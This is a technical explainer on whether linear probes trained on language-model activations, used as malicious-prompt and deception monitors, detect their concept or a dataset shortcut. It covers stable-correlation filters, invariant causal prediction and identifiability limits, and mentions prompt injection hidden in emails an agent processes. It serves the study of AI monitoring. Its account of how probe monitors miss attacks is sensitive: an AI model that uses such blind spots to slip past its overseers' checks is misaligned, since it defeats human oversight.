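# Certifying That a Linear Probe Detects a Concept Rather Than a Dataset Shortcut

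## What a linear probe is and what certifying one would mean

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true or whether a prompt has a malicious purpose. Probes are attractive as monitors because they take little compute to train and almost none to run, since the model has to compute its activations anyway. But a probe can score almost perfectly on its test data without detecting the property at all, by relying on some other feature of the text that correlates with the label. Certifying a probe means stating what it detects, together with the assumptions and tests that support the statement. How useful a certificate is depends first on what it claims, and people can mean quite different things when they call a probe "validated".

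### Activations, probes and scores

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has its own vector, a list of numbers called activations, which is 4,096 long in Meta's Llama-3-8B. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the vector that runs from layer to layer is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map. This is one reason to probe with a linear classifier, because if the classifier can pick a property out of the stream, the next layer could too, though it may not.

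To classify a whole prompt, researchers need a single vector for it. Many take the activation at the last token, because in these models information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last vector can carry something about the entire prompt. Others average over all the tokens. Call the chosen vector h. The probe then computes a score

s = w·h + b

where w holds one weight for each number in h, the product w·h multiplies every activation by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant that sets the threshold. A score above zero counts as a detection. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along it a prompt lies. Training adjusts w and b and leaves the language model alone. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, points out that the resulting performance figure depends on the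 dataset behind the probe as well as on the model under study.

Two common ways to find w are logistic regression and the difference of class means. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and searches for the w and b that make the training labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. The difference of class means subtracts the average h over the negative examples from the average over the positive ones, so w = μ₊ − μ₋. The two methods can give different directions from the same data. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) construct a case in which truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature lies along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression tilts w away from the truth direction to cancel interference from the other feature, while the difference of means points along the truth direction. Both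 methods use only activations and labels. If two properties coincide throughout the training data, no fitting method can reveal which one the labels stood for.

The usual metric for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positives that the probe catches against the share of negatives that it wrongly flags, as the threshold varies. The area equals the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, and Sameni (2025) gives a proof in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*. For example, three malicious prompts and two benign ones form six malicious-benign pairs. If the malicious prompt scores higher in five of them, the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means that negatives outscore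 positives more often than the reverse.

The AUROC depends only on order, so the constant b does not affect it, and a probe with an AUROC of 1 may still flag every prompt or none. The proportion of positives to negatives does not matter either, as long as there are some of each. With only one class there are no pairs to compare, and the formula in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) becomes zero divided by zero. This is a problem in a field where many datasets contain only malicious prompts or only benign ones.

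A probe's weights are hard to interpret, because the individual numbers in h rarely stand for one thing. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that rewrites activations in a more legible code. Its encoder maps h to a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero for any given input, and its decoder rebuilds h from that list. The training objective penalises both the rebuilding error and the amount of activity in the code:

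‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖z‖₁

Here z is the code, ĥ is the rebuilt activation, and α is a constant that sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. Each entry of z is an SAE feature, which ideally corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as email headers or requests for instructions. Researchers can train a probe on z instead of h, so that each weight belongs to a feature they can look up. They can also train a probe on h and measure how closely its direction w aligns with each feature's decoder direction. With either method, a feature that is easy to interpret may still not represent the concept the probe is meant to detect.

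### A probe that may detect emails

Suppose a developer wants a probe for malicious prompts. The developer labels every email in a batch of ordinary business emails benign, and every prompt in a batch of role-play prompts malicious. The role-play prompts ask the model to play a character who explains how to make a toxin. Each batch is a prompt collection, a set of prompts with a common source, format or method of construction. This example is similar to real practice. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) describes benchmarks that combine benign sources such as the Enron emails with attack datasets such as WildJailbreak.

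The concept is the property that the developer wants to detect, here malicious purpose, and its definition must not depend on either collection. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) define a concept by the features that determine whether something is an instance of it. They then write examples with and without the concept on the same sentence templates, so that as little else as possible predicts the label. The developer in the example did not do this, so "looks like an email" predicts the label perfectly, as do "comes from an office" and "does not ask the model to play a character". Each is a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but is not the concept. Fomin observes that when a collection has only one label, any feature that identifies the collection also predicts the class.

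In a toy version, the activation has just two numbers. The first is 1 for a malicious purpose and 0 otherwise. The second is 3 for an email and 0 otherwise, so format changes the activation more than purpose does. The benign emails are at (0, 3) and the malicious role-plays are at (1, 0). The difference of means is w = (1, −3), and logistic regression finds the same direction. Setting b = 4 puts the threshold halfway between the two groups.

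| Prompt | In the training data? | Activation h | Score w·h + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious role-play | yes | (1, 0) | +5 |
| Benign email | yes | (0, 3) | −5 |
| Malicious email | no | (1, 3) | −4 |
| Harmless role-play | no | (0, 0) | +4 |

The AUROC is 1 on the training data but 0 on the other two kinds of prompt, because every harmless role-play scores higher than every malicious email. The probe gives some weight to malicious purpose, so the malicious email scores −4 rather than −5, but it gives much more weight to format.

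"Not an email" is a rival label here, a property other than the concept that agrees with the concept's label on the training data and could explain the probe's score. A shortcut is a feature the probe can put weight on, whereas a rival label is a second way of sorting the same prompts, so the probe can be tested against it. Rival labels can be subtle. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) suspect that malicious-prompt probes follow the phrasing of instructions and the presence of trigger words, in which case they would flag "How to kill a Python process" as dangerous.

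One way to expose a rival is to compare parts of the data in which it relates to the label differently. Each such part is called an environment, and researchers often treat each prompt collection as one. Marks and Tegmark give an example using statements about cities. In statements like "The city of Paris is in France", a close association between the two names goes with truth. When "not" is added to every statement, close association goes with falsehood, while truth still matches the label. The stable-correlation filter uses this contrast by keeping a feature only if its correlation with the label is similar, or has the same sign, in every environment. The two collections in the email example cannot serve as separate environments for this filter, because the label never varies within either one and so no correlation can be computed.

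### Three claims a certificate could make

A certificate for the malicious-prompt probe could assert any of the following.

- **(a)** The probe predicts the label on new collections.
- **(b)** The probe follows the concept, and not a named rival label, where the two disagree.
- **(c)** The model itself uses the direction that the probe reads.

The claims get progressively stronger. Claim (a) is about a score and a label, (b) is about what the score measures, and (c) is about how the model works.

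Claim (a) can hold without (b). If the developer tests the toy probe on support emails from a software company and role-play attacks from a different forum, the writers and vocabulary are new, but the scores are still −5 and +5 because the benign prompts are still emails and the malicious ones are still role-play. The probe will keep succeeding as long as that pattern holds, but it will fail on a malicious email. This failure matters because in a prompt-injection attack, the harmful instruction is often inside an email or document that an AI agent has to process.

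The toy probe ranks the disagreeing cases in the wrong order, but (b) can also fail when the ranking is right. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) compares two scores, T and T + αN, where T is 1 if the concept is present, N is 1 if the rival property (Klein's term is "nuisance") is present, and α lies between 0 and 1. If T marks malicious purpose, N marks role-play format and α is 0.5, the second score is 1.5 for a malicious role-play, 1 for a malicious email, 0.5 for a harmless role-play and 0 for a harmless email. Every malicious prompt outranks every harmless one, so the AUROC is 1, the same as for T alone. Yet recasting a harmless email as a harmless role-play raises the score by half as much as changing its purpose would, and a threshold of 0.4 would flag the harmless role-play.

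So a good ranking is not enough to establish (b), which also requires the score to stay the same when the rival changes and the concept does not. Psychologists who design tests call this discriminant validity. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a measure of depression, which should not turn out to be a measure of anxiety. A test of (b) therefore needs all four combinations of concept and rival. If the test set contained only malicious emails and harmless role-plays, a probe that detected only whether a text was an email would reach an AUROC of 1.

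Claim (b) covers only the rival explanations it lists. A probe that ignores email format may still respond to trigger words, so Klein asks anyone who says a direction measures a concept to name the plausible rivals and report a check against each.

Satisfying (b) does not guarantee (c) either. An early layer could write "malicious purpose" into the residual stream along two separate directions, while the later layers that determine whether the model refuses read only one of them. The other copy can remain unused because, as Elhage and colleagues note, information in the stream persists until some layer removes it. A probe that reads the unused copy would track malicious purpose in all four combinations and so satisfy (b). Deleting that copy would stop the probe from detecting malicious purpose but would not change the model's refusals.

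Belinkov attributes this gap to the probe being trained separately, after the model, without reference to how the model uses its activations. Inspecting w does not close the gap. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) argues that the features most closely aligned with a probe's direction need not be the ones the model uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) gives one reason, which is that in a finite sample even an unused direction has a small covariance with the label by chance, and a fitting method can pick this up. Testing (c) requires intervening on the activations along the direction and observing whether the model's behaviour changes.

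Someone who only wants to filter incoming prompts may not need (c), because a probe can be useful for filtering whether or not the model uses the direction it reads. But (c) is necessary for a claim such as "the model recognises this request as malicious and refuses for that reason." Meeting (c) alone doesn't show that a probe detects the intended concept. A model might well use an "email" direction to choose a formal tone for its reply, and a probe along that direction would satisfy (c) while detecting only emails.

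### Why a random split tests none of them

The most common evaluation shuffles the available prompts, trains the probe on perhaps 80 per cent of them and tests it on the rest. Testing on held-out prompts can reveal whether the probe has memorised its training examples, which is possible when it has thousands of weights and only a few hundred prompts to fit. Control tasks, which train a probe on randomly assigned labels, address the same problem. But the test prompts come from the same source as the training prompts and share any accidental patterns in how they were constructed.

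Suppose the developer publishes the emails and role-plays as a single collection and splits it at random. Accuracy on the held-out part doesn't test claim (a), because those prompts come from the same collection. It doesn't test (b), because the held-out part contains no malicious email and no harmless role-play, and even ten million more prompts from the same two sources would include none. It doesn't test (c) either, because the calculation multiplies h from one layer by w and compares the result with a label, without measuring what the later layers do with h.

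## How a stable-correlation filter works

Random splitting also discards the record of which collection each prompt came from. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, make this criticism of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The digits came from different writers working under different conditions, and the compilers shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. If the compilers had kept the writers separate, researchers could have checked which patterns hold for all of them. A stable-correlation filter runs that kind of check on a probe's candidate features before anyone trains the probe, using prompt collections in place of writers.

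### The rule and its variants

The candidate features can be the entries of the activation h, the entries of an SAE code, or any other measurements on a prompt. Let X_j be the value of feature j and Y the label, 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. The filter has three steps.

1. In each environment e, compute ρ_j(e) = Corr(X_j, Y) from the prompts in that environment alone.
2. Compare the values of ρ_j(e) across environments, and keep or discard feature j.
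3. Train the probe on the features that are left.

The correlation is the Pearson correlation, which is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations, so it lies between −1 and 1.

Step 2 comes in several versions. A sign rule keeps feature j if ρ_j(e) is positive in every environment or negative in every environment. A size rule keeps it if the smallest |ρ_j(e)| passes a threshold. A range rule computes

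v_j = max ρ_j(e) − min ρ_j(e)

and keeps the feature if v_j is small. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, recommend v_j as a diagnostic. If the predictive features fall into a clearly stable group and a clearly varying group, they expect simple screening to work.

Two of these rules are clearly flawed when used alone. The size rule ignores direction, so it can keep a feature that correlates with the label at +0.6 in one collection and −0.6 in the next. The range rule keeps features unrelated to the label, because a correlation of zero in every collection is stable. A sensible filter would combine the two rules.

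All three rules also get harder to pass as the developer adds collections, and one small or odd collection can make a good feature fail. Li, Sesia and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for consistent associations with a multi-environment knockoff filter*, offer a weaker standard, "partial consistency", which requires an association in at least r of the E environments. A related method, the AND-mask, applies the sign rule during training instead of before it. It updates a parameter only if the gradients from a set share of environments have the same sign. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) motivates this by observing that averaging gradients over environments can act like a logical OR, so that a pattern useful in only some of them still gets learned. According to *SAND-mask* (2021), choosing the share means trading the benefits of masking against "dead zones", where the environments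 disagree and training stalls.

### An example with three collections

Suppose the developer of the malicious-prompt probe now has three collections of labelled prompts, A, B and C. Half the prompts in each of A and B are malicious, compared with 10 per cent in C. The developer is considering three features. The first responds to malicious purpose, but noisily. The second responds to role-play format, which is associated with malicious prompts in A and B but mostly with harmless fiction in C. The third responds to length, which is associated with malicious prompts in all three collections because the attackers pad their requests with backstory.

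| Feature | ρ in A | ρ in B | ρ in C | Same sign? | Smallest size | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious purpose (concept) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.29 | yes | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Role-play format | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.60 | no | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| Length | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 | yes | 0.60 | 0.02 |

The sign rule removes format and keeps purpose and length. A range rule with a limit of 0.1 keeps only length, so it discards the concept, purpose, and the probe trains on a shortcut. A size rule with a threshold of 0.3 is worse because it discards purpose and keeps both shortcuts, format and length.

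The sign rule does best here only because the format shortcut reverses in C. Many shortcuts weaken without reversing. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a classifier for photographs of cows and camels, where 95 per cent of the animals stand on their usual background (grass for cows, sand for camels) in one environment and 70 per cent in another. With equal numbers of each animal, the correlation between background and label is 0.90 in the first environment and 0.40 in the second. The sign rule keeps background, while the range rule drops it. Gu and colleagues add that a classifier that ignores background will probably do worse wherever more than half the animals stand on their usual background.

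### Correlation moves with the base rate

The concept's correlation falls to 0.29 in collection C even though the feature responds to malicious prompts exactly as before. The cause is the share of malicious prompts. Suppose the feature has a standard deviation of 1 within each class and its average is d higher for malicious prompts than for benign ones. Let p be the malicious share. The covariance of the feature and the label is then dp(1−p), the variance of the label is p(1−p), and the variance of the feature is 1 + d²p(1−p), where the second term comes from the gap between the classes. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

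ρ = d√(p(1−p)) / √(1 + d²p(1−p))

With d = 1, this is 0.45 at p = 0.5 and 0.29 at p = 0.1.

Real collections differ by at least this much. In Fomin's benchmark, the collections with both labels range from 30 per cent malicious (safeguard) through 50 per cent (jayavibhav) to 91 per cent (WildJailbreak) and 95 per cent (BIPIA). A feature with d = 1 in all of them would have correlations of 0.42, 0.45, 0.28 and 0.21. That range is more than twice the 0.1 limit, so a range rule would reject the feature only because the collections have different proportions of malicious examples.

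The remedy is to weight the prompts so that both classes count equally in every collection, or to solve the formula for d and compare that instead:

d = ρ / √(p(1−p)(1−ρ²))

In the three-collection example, the concept's correlation becomes 0.45 throughout, while length's becomes 0.60, 0.62 and 0.79. Length's correlation is highest in C because, at a base rate of 10 per cent, a raw correlation of 0.61 requires a much wider gap between the classes (d is about 2.6, against 1.5 in A). The range rule now keeps the concept and rejects length, reversing its earlier result, but only because of the numbers in this example. If the attackers' prompts were longer by the same 1.5 standard deviations in every collection, length would also pass the corrected rule, and its higher correlation would make it look like the better feature.

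However the collections are weighted, a correlation cannot be computed in one that has only one class. This rules out 11 of the 17 collections in Fomin's main evaluation, so a filter that treats each collection as an environment can use only the other six, which hold 40,992 of the 105,034 prompts (39 per cent). The developer could pair each all-malicious collection with an all-benign one, but that brings back the problem of the emails and role-plays. If most of the benign collections are written in ordinary business English, "not business English" will correlate positively with malice in most pairs, and the filter will keep it. The correlation is also undefined when an SAE feature never fires in a collection, which can happen if the feature fires rarely and the collection is small.

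### The stricter methods behind it

The filter is a simplified relative of invariant causal prediction, a method that Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen developed in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) to find the direct causes of a variable Y. The method relies on the fact that Y depends on its direct causes in the same way in every environment, provided that the environments differ only through changes to variables other than Y. It regresses Y on every possible subset of the variables and accepts a subset if a statistical test detects no difference between environments in the coefficients or the residuals (the errors left over). It then returns the variables that belong to every accepted subset.

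If the test wrongly rejects a good subset with probability at most α, the true set of causes passes with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it passes, the output contains only true causes, because the output is the intersection of all subsets that pass. The output may also be empty. With a single environment, the empty subset always counts as stable, so the method identifies no causes. Gu and colleagues note that the method also easily returns the empty set when the environments differ too little.

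Invariant risk minimization, the proposal of Arjovsky and colleagues, drops the requirement that the variables be given in advance. It looks for a representation Φ of the input on which one classifier is optimal in every environment at once. For the usual loss functions this means that the expected label at a given value of Φ is the same everywhere:

E[Y | Φ(X) = h] in environment e = E[Y | Φ(X) = h] in environment e′

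This is hard to impose directly, so the practical version, IRMv1, adds a penalty to the training loss. For each environment, the penalty measures how fast the error changes when the predictor's output is scaled slightly up or down. If the predictor is already optimal in that environment, rescaling can't reduce the error, so the penalty is zero.

Both methods require more than a stable correlation, and an example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows the difference. X₁ is random with variance σ². Y is X₁ plus noise, also of variance σ². X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1, so it is an effect of Y. σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The correlation of X₁ with Y is 0.71 in both. The correlation of X₂ with Y is 0.976 in the first and 0.988 in the second, a range of about 0.01. Every version of the filter therefore keeps both features, and X₂ looks much stronger.

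Predicting Y from X₁ alone gives a slope of 1 in both environments. Predicting it from both variables gives X₁ a slope of 0.09 and X₂ a slope of 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Only the regression on X₁ alone is exactly stable, and only that one would still work in an environment where something sets X₂ to a million. Invariant causal prediction would reject even X₁, because the leftover noise has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Invariant risk minimization accepts X₁ because it compares only expected values.

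The practical form of invariant risk minimization is less dependable than its definition. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the linear variant can miss natural invariances, even on very simple problems like those used to motivate the method, and can generalise worse than ordinary training.

The base-rate problem also affects both methods. Suppose the noisy purpose feature has d = 1, with values that follow a bell curve around 0 for benign prompts and around 1 for malicious ones. A prompt with a value of 1 has a 62 per cent chance of being malicious when half the prompts are malicious, but a 15 per cent chance when a tenth are. Both methods would count the feature as unstable because the expected label at a given feature value has changed. Setting the malicious share of a collection to a tenth alters Y directly, which is the one kind of change that Peters and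 colleagues rule out.

The filter is looser than invariant causal prediction but much faster. For five environments and 131,072 features, the size of the SAE code that Fomin used with Llama-3.1-8B, it needs about 655,000 correlations, which a laptop can compute. Invariant causal prediction tests subsets of variables, and the number of subsets doubles with each added variable, reaching about a million at 20 variables. Gu and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a non-empty stable subset exists is NP-hard, including when there are only two environments and all the correlations are known exactly. No known algorithm solves NP-hard problems in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Fast methods, however, need more data. On synthetic problems that Zhou and colleagues built to contain many near-stable decoys, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many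 samples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy.

### Screening features does not screen the probe

A probe adds its features together, and the weight it gives each one depends on the others. Kabus, Kordtomeikel and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations*, had to deal with this when they ran invariant causal prediction on correlations alone. They inferred the correlations from a language model's judgements about which of two patients a third resembled, so they had no raw data to regress. For variables scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the regression slopes are

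β = R⁻¹r

where r lists each feature's correlation with the label and R holds the correlations of the features with one another. The filter looks only at r.

Suppose two features correlate with the label at 0.6 and 0.4 in each of two collections. Every rule keeps both features. In the first collection the features are uncorrelated with each other, and the best slopes are 0.6 and 0.4. In the second they correlate at 0.8, and the best slopes are 0.78 and −0.22. The second feature should therefore count towards malice in the first collection and against it in the second, even though its correlation with the label is the same in both.

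A filter that tests features one at a time can also keep features that together encode the shortcut it was meant to remove. Let C be a purpose feature that correlates with the label at 0.5 in two balanced collections, and F a format feature that correlates at +0.3 in the first and −0.3 in the second. Given C and F, a sign rule keeps C and drops F. But suppose one neuron carries C + F and another carries C − F. If C and F have equal variance and vary independently within each class, the first neuron's correlations are 0.53 and 0.15, and the second's are 0.15 and 0.53. The sign rule keeps both neurons because all four correlations are positive, and a probe can then recover F by subtracting one neuron from the other. A range rule with a limit of 0.1 drops both neurons and loses the concept along with the shortcut. The filter's result therefore depends on the choice of axes, even though the activations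 hold the same information either way.

Something like this rebuilding may be happening in Fomin's data. Fomin examined the 50 SAE features with the largest weights in the Llama probe and flagged 14 as shortcuts using coefficient retention, which measures whether a feature's weight survives when a collection is removed. Deleting all 14 changed the pooled AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points. Fomin attributes the small change to other features compensating for the deleted ones.

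The dependence on axes is a reason to prefer SAE features to neurons, since each SAE feature is supposed to stand for one thing. But SAE features can also change when an SAE is retrained. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs that differ only in their random training seed. About 64 per cent of features reappeared across seeds at a sparsity level of 64 (roughly, 64 active features per token), about 56 per cent at 128, and almost none at 256. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) find that the features that don't reappear still lie in a region of activation space that does. The SAEs divide this region differently, much as the same plane can have C and F as its axes or C + F and C − F. A verdict on one of these unstable features may therefore not apply to any feature in a retrained SAE, although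 Gerasimov and colleagues also find that each of these features has little effect individually.

Principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, are a third option. They don't depend on a training seed, but they depend on the prompts used to compute them and don't necessarily correspond to concepts. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports that a deception probe trained on role-play scenarios nearly matched probes trained on the target data when it used 8 to 15 well-chosen components. However, the search that chose them used labels from the target data, which a developer screening for stability would not have.

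### Features that pass by chance

With enough candidates, some will look stable by chance. If none of the 131,072 SAE features were related to the label, the sign of each correlation would be a coin flip in each environment. The chance of five matching signs would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1/16, so about 8,192 features would pass the sign rule. With three environments, about 32,768 would pass. The developer would need 19 environments to bring the expected number below one.

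A minimum size helps a great deal, because the correlation of an unrelated feature shrinks as the sample grows, with a typical size of about 1/√n for n prompts. That is 0.014 in a collection of 5,000 but 0.043 in deepset, the smallest mixed collection in Fomin's benchmark, with 546 prompts. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for how much data screening on the range needs. If the ranges of the stable and unstable features differ by at least Δ, the smallest environment must have on the order of

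log(d|E| / δ) / Δ²

prompts, where d is now the number of features, |E| the number of environments and δ the acceptable chance of failure. For 131,072 features, five environments, δ = 0.05 and Δ = 0.1, this comes to about 1,640, multiplied by a constant that the result leaves unspecified. The number of features hardly matters, since doubling it adds only about 70 prompts, but halving Δ quadruples the requirement.

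Li and colleagues point out that keeping only the features whose correlations are statistically significant in every collection does not control the share of false discoveries, even if every separate test does. Suppose each of two collections yields 100 features, 10 of them false, and only five features have a real association in both. In a bad case, the 10 false features from each collection are among the real ones from the other. The shared list then has 25 features, and 20 of them are wrong.

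Their alternative pairs every feature with a synthetic version, called a knockoff, which relates to the other features just as the original does but which the statistician generates without looking at the label. A model then receives both, and the statistician records how much more important the original is than its knockoff. If the original has no association with the label beyond what the other features already explain, the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the statistician can use the negative differences to estimate how many of the positive ones are probably luck. Li and colleagues used this method on about 600,000 genetic variants from 500,000 people, so the number of SAE features is no obstacle. But generating knockoffs requires a good model of how the features vary together. Geneticists have one, while a developer working with SAE features would first have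 to build it. The method also protects only against chance associations. The length feature in the three-collection example would easily pass if no other feature accounted for its association with the label, because attackers in all three collections do write longer prompts.

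## When stability across environments can single out a concept

A developer would notice that length is different from malicious purpose and could remove it by hand. But raw activations have no names, and the description of an SAE feature is a guess, so for most features the developer has to rely on stability alone. The argument that stability is enough runs as follows.

1. The concept has the same relation to the label in every environment.
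2. Every shortcut has a different relation to the label in at least one environment.
3. Every environment contains enough prompts to reveal the differences.
4. So a feature with the same relation to the label everywhere is the concept.

The claim about the concept ensures that the filter keeps the concept. The conclusion rests mainly on the claim about shortcuts, which is false if even one shortcut never varies. Work on invariant learning usually assumes these claims. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) assumes both in its problem setup, where the label's distribution given the causal features is the same in every environment and the spurious features shift. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) assumes that at least one stable set of features exists. Such assumptions are reasonable for analysing a method, but certifying a probe requires grounds for believing that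 the claims hold for particular prompt collections.

In language, there is some reason to expect relations that depend on meaning to be more stable across environments than those that don't, because how often people use a word varies between kinds of text while its meaning mostly stays the same. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) considers reviews in which both "pizza" and "amazing" go with positive sentiment. Reviewers who dislike pizza are much easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint, so the link between "amazing" and positive sentiment should be more stable.

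But a probe's features measure the concept imperfectly, and their relation to the label can change for several reasons. The correlation changes with the share of malicious prompts. Two collections may also define "malicious" differently, with one counting any attempt to override a system's instructions and the other counting only requests for something harmful. Or a feature may respond strongly to a blatant request for a toxin and weakly to an instruction hidden in an email. In each case the filter may discard the concept, which is wasteful but leads to a false certification only if a shortcut passes in its place.

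### A shortcut that never varies

Code the label as Y = +1 for malicious and −1 for benign, with equal numbers of each. Let a purpose feature be C = Y + noise and a length feature be L = μY + noise, where the two noises are independent and each has variance 1. The correlation of L with the label is

ρ = μ / √(μ² + 1)

With μ = 1.5, the correlation for L is 0.83 and the correlation for C is 0.71. If μ is 1.5 in every collection, C, L and Y have the same joint distribution everywhere, so neither correlation varies, and neither does any other quantity computed from that distribution. The best linear probe on the two features gives length 1.5 times the weight it gives purpose. This probe is the best one in every collection, so invariant risk minimization does not penalize it.

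More prompts would only make the estimates of 0.71 and 0.83 more precise. The formulas for C and L differ only in a constant, so we can't tell from the data which one is the concept. The stable-correlation filter returns both features. Invariant causal prediction would at least return an empty set here, because collections this similar amount to a single environment.

Shortcuts of this kind can arise when collections share a method of construction. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) models an annotator who draws examples from an unbiased pool. Whenever a certain word appears with the "wrong" label, the annotator rejects the example with probability r and draws again. Among the examples that contain the word, the expected share with the "right" label is then 1/(2 − r), or two thirds when r is 0.5. If several collections use the same instructions and so produce the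 same r, they all have the same expected share. A larger sample reduces the random variation around that share but doesn't move the share towards a half.

*The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) likewise lists annotation conventions and camera artefacts among the things that can stay constant across every observed environment without being part of what a researcher wants to learn. Natural language inference, where a model has to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, provides a real example. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that negation words go with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions. Negation might therefore seem to be a stable sign of contradiction across ten crowdsourced collections, but a single collection of natural text could show that it is not.

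### How different the environments must be

Zhou and colleagues turn this into a theorem. In their model an activation with d dimensions has an invariant part with k dimensions, which determines the label up to noise, and a spurious part with the remaining d − k. The spurious part in environment e is

X_sp = μ_e Y + noise

where μ_e is a list of d − k numbers, one per shortcut. If μ_e is the same in every environment, the concept is unidentifiable however large the sample. Their proof is the argument above. The joint distribution of activations and label is identical everywhere, so every set of k directions passes the invariance test, including sets made entirely of shortcuts.

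They use γ to measure how much the environments differ. For each shortcut, they compute its average at a given value of the concept features, then the range of that average across environments. They keep the largest range among the shortcuts, and γ is the root mean square of this largest range over the values of the concept features. A large γ therefore shows only that at least one shortcut varies a lot. Suppose role-play format has μ = 2, 1 and −1 in collections A, B and C, while length has μ = 1.5 in all three. In a model with one concept dimension of variance 1, γ is 3, but the length shortcut is still undetectable.

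A stricter measure has to cover every direction. Zhou and colleagues take the difference between μ_e and μ_e′ for each pair of environments, multiply it by its own transpose, and add up the results to get a matrix F. In the example, the differences are (1, 0), (3, 0) and (2, 0), so

F = [14 0; 0 0]

The zero in the lower right corner is for length. It would remain zero after ten more collections with μ = 1.5 for length, but one collection in which malicious prompts were no longer than benign ones would make it nonzero. If F has full rank, meaning that every combination of shortcuts varies across environments, the concept is identifiable unless the effects of two environments happen to cancel exactly.

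The rank of F is at most the number of environments minus one, so full rank requires at least d − k + 1 environments. For a one-dimensional concept in the 4,096-dimensional activations of Llama-3-8B, that means at least 4,096 prompt collections. The six mixed collections in Fomin's benchmark could satisfy the condition only in a space of six or fewer dimensions.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In synthetic tests, Zhou and colleagues typically used 20 features, four of which were the concept, and only four environments. Some settings gave perfect feature selection, although full rank would have required 17 environments. Other methods also require fewer environments when shortcuts vary in more ways. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) gives two algorithms. The one that compares averages requires a number of environments proportional to the number of spurious dimensions,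 while the one that compares covariances requires only a constant number. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) proves that the number can grow with the logarithm of the number of spurious dimensions if the covariances of the shortcuts vary randomly between environments. But no comparison between environments can detect a shortcut whose average, spread and relations to the other features and the label are the same in all of them.

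The claim about sample size is easier to satisfy. Zhou and colleagues find a threshold, in prompts per environment, of

n* = C₀ · k(d − k) / (|E|γ²)

where |E| is the number of environments and C₀ is a constant that depends on the noise and the covariances. Well below n*, no method can recover the concept reliably. Above it, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/(nγ²), so halving γ quadruples the data needed. The result assumes that F varies enough in its weakest direction, which again requires full rank. With 4,096 collections and a one-dimensional concept, the threshold is about C₀/γ², or 100 times C₀ per collection at γ = 0.1. Unless C₀ is very large, a developer would run out of distinct collections long before running out of prompts.

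Experiments support this. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of concept features correctly selected from 0.20 to 1.00, while raising the sample size from 200 to 2,000 increased it from 0.70 to 1.00. Random guessing would achieve 0.20, since four of the 20 features were concept features. On an image benchmark where the colour of a digit is the shortcut, raising γ from 0 to 0.8 increased invariant risk minimization's accuracy on the worst-served group from 0.61 to 0.84. The accuracy of ordinary training rose from 0.54 to 0.76, so more varied data helped even without a special method.

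Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating how diverse the environments are before blaming an algorithm for a failure. They calculate the range of each feature's correlation with the label across environments, then take the median over all features. A low median is a useful warning, but a high median is weaker evidence that the environments are diverse enough. The median can be high even when one strong shortcut's correlation with the label stays constant, and differences in the share of malicious prompts also raise it.

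### When screening single features is sound

Even if the environments identify the concept, finding it may take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct data with a one-dimensional concept and as few as two environments. Exhaustive search finds the concept from a moderate sample, but no fast algorithm can get close to it. The proof assumes that a certain sparse-recovery problem is hard on average, which related hardness results support but don't prove. The construction is also a worst case, so the concept may be much easier to find in typical activations.

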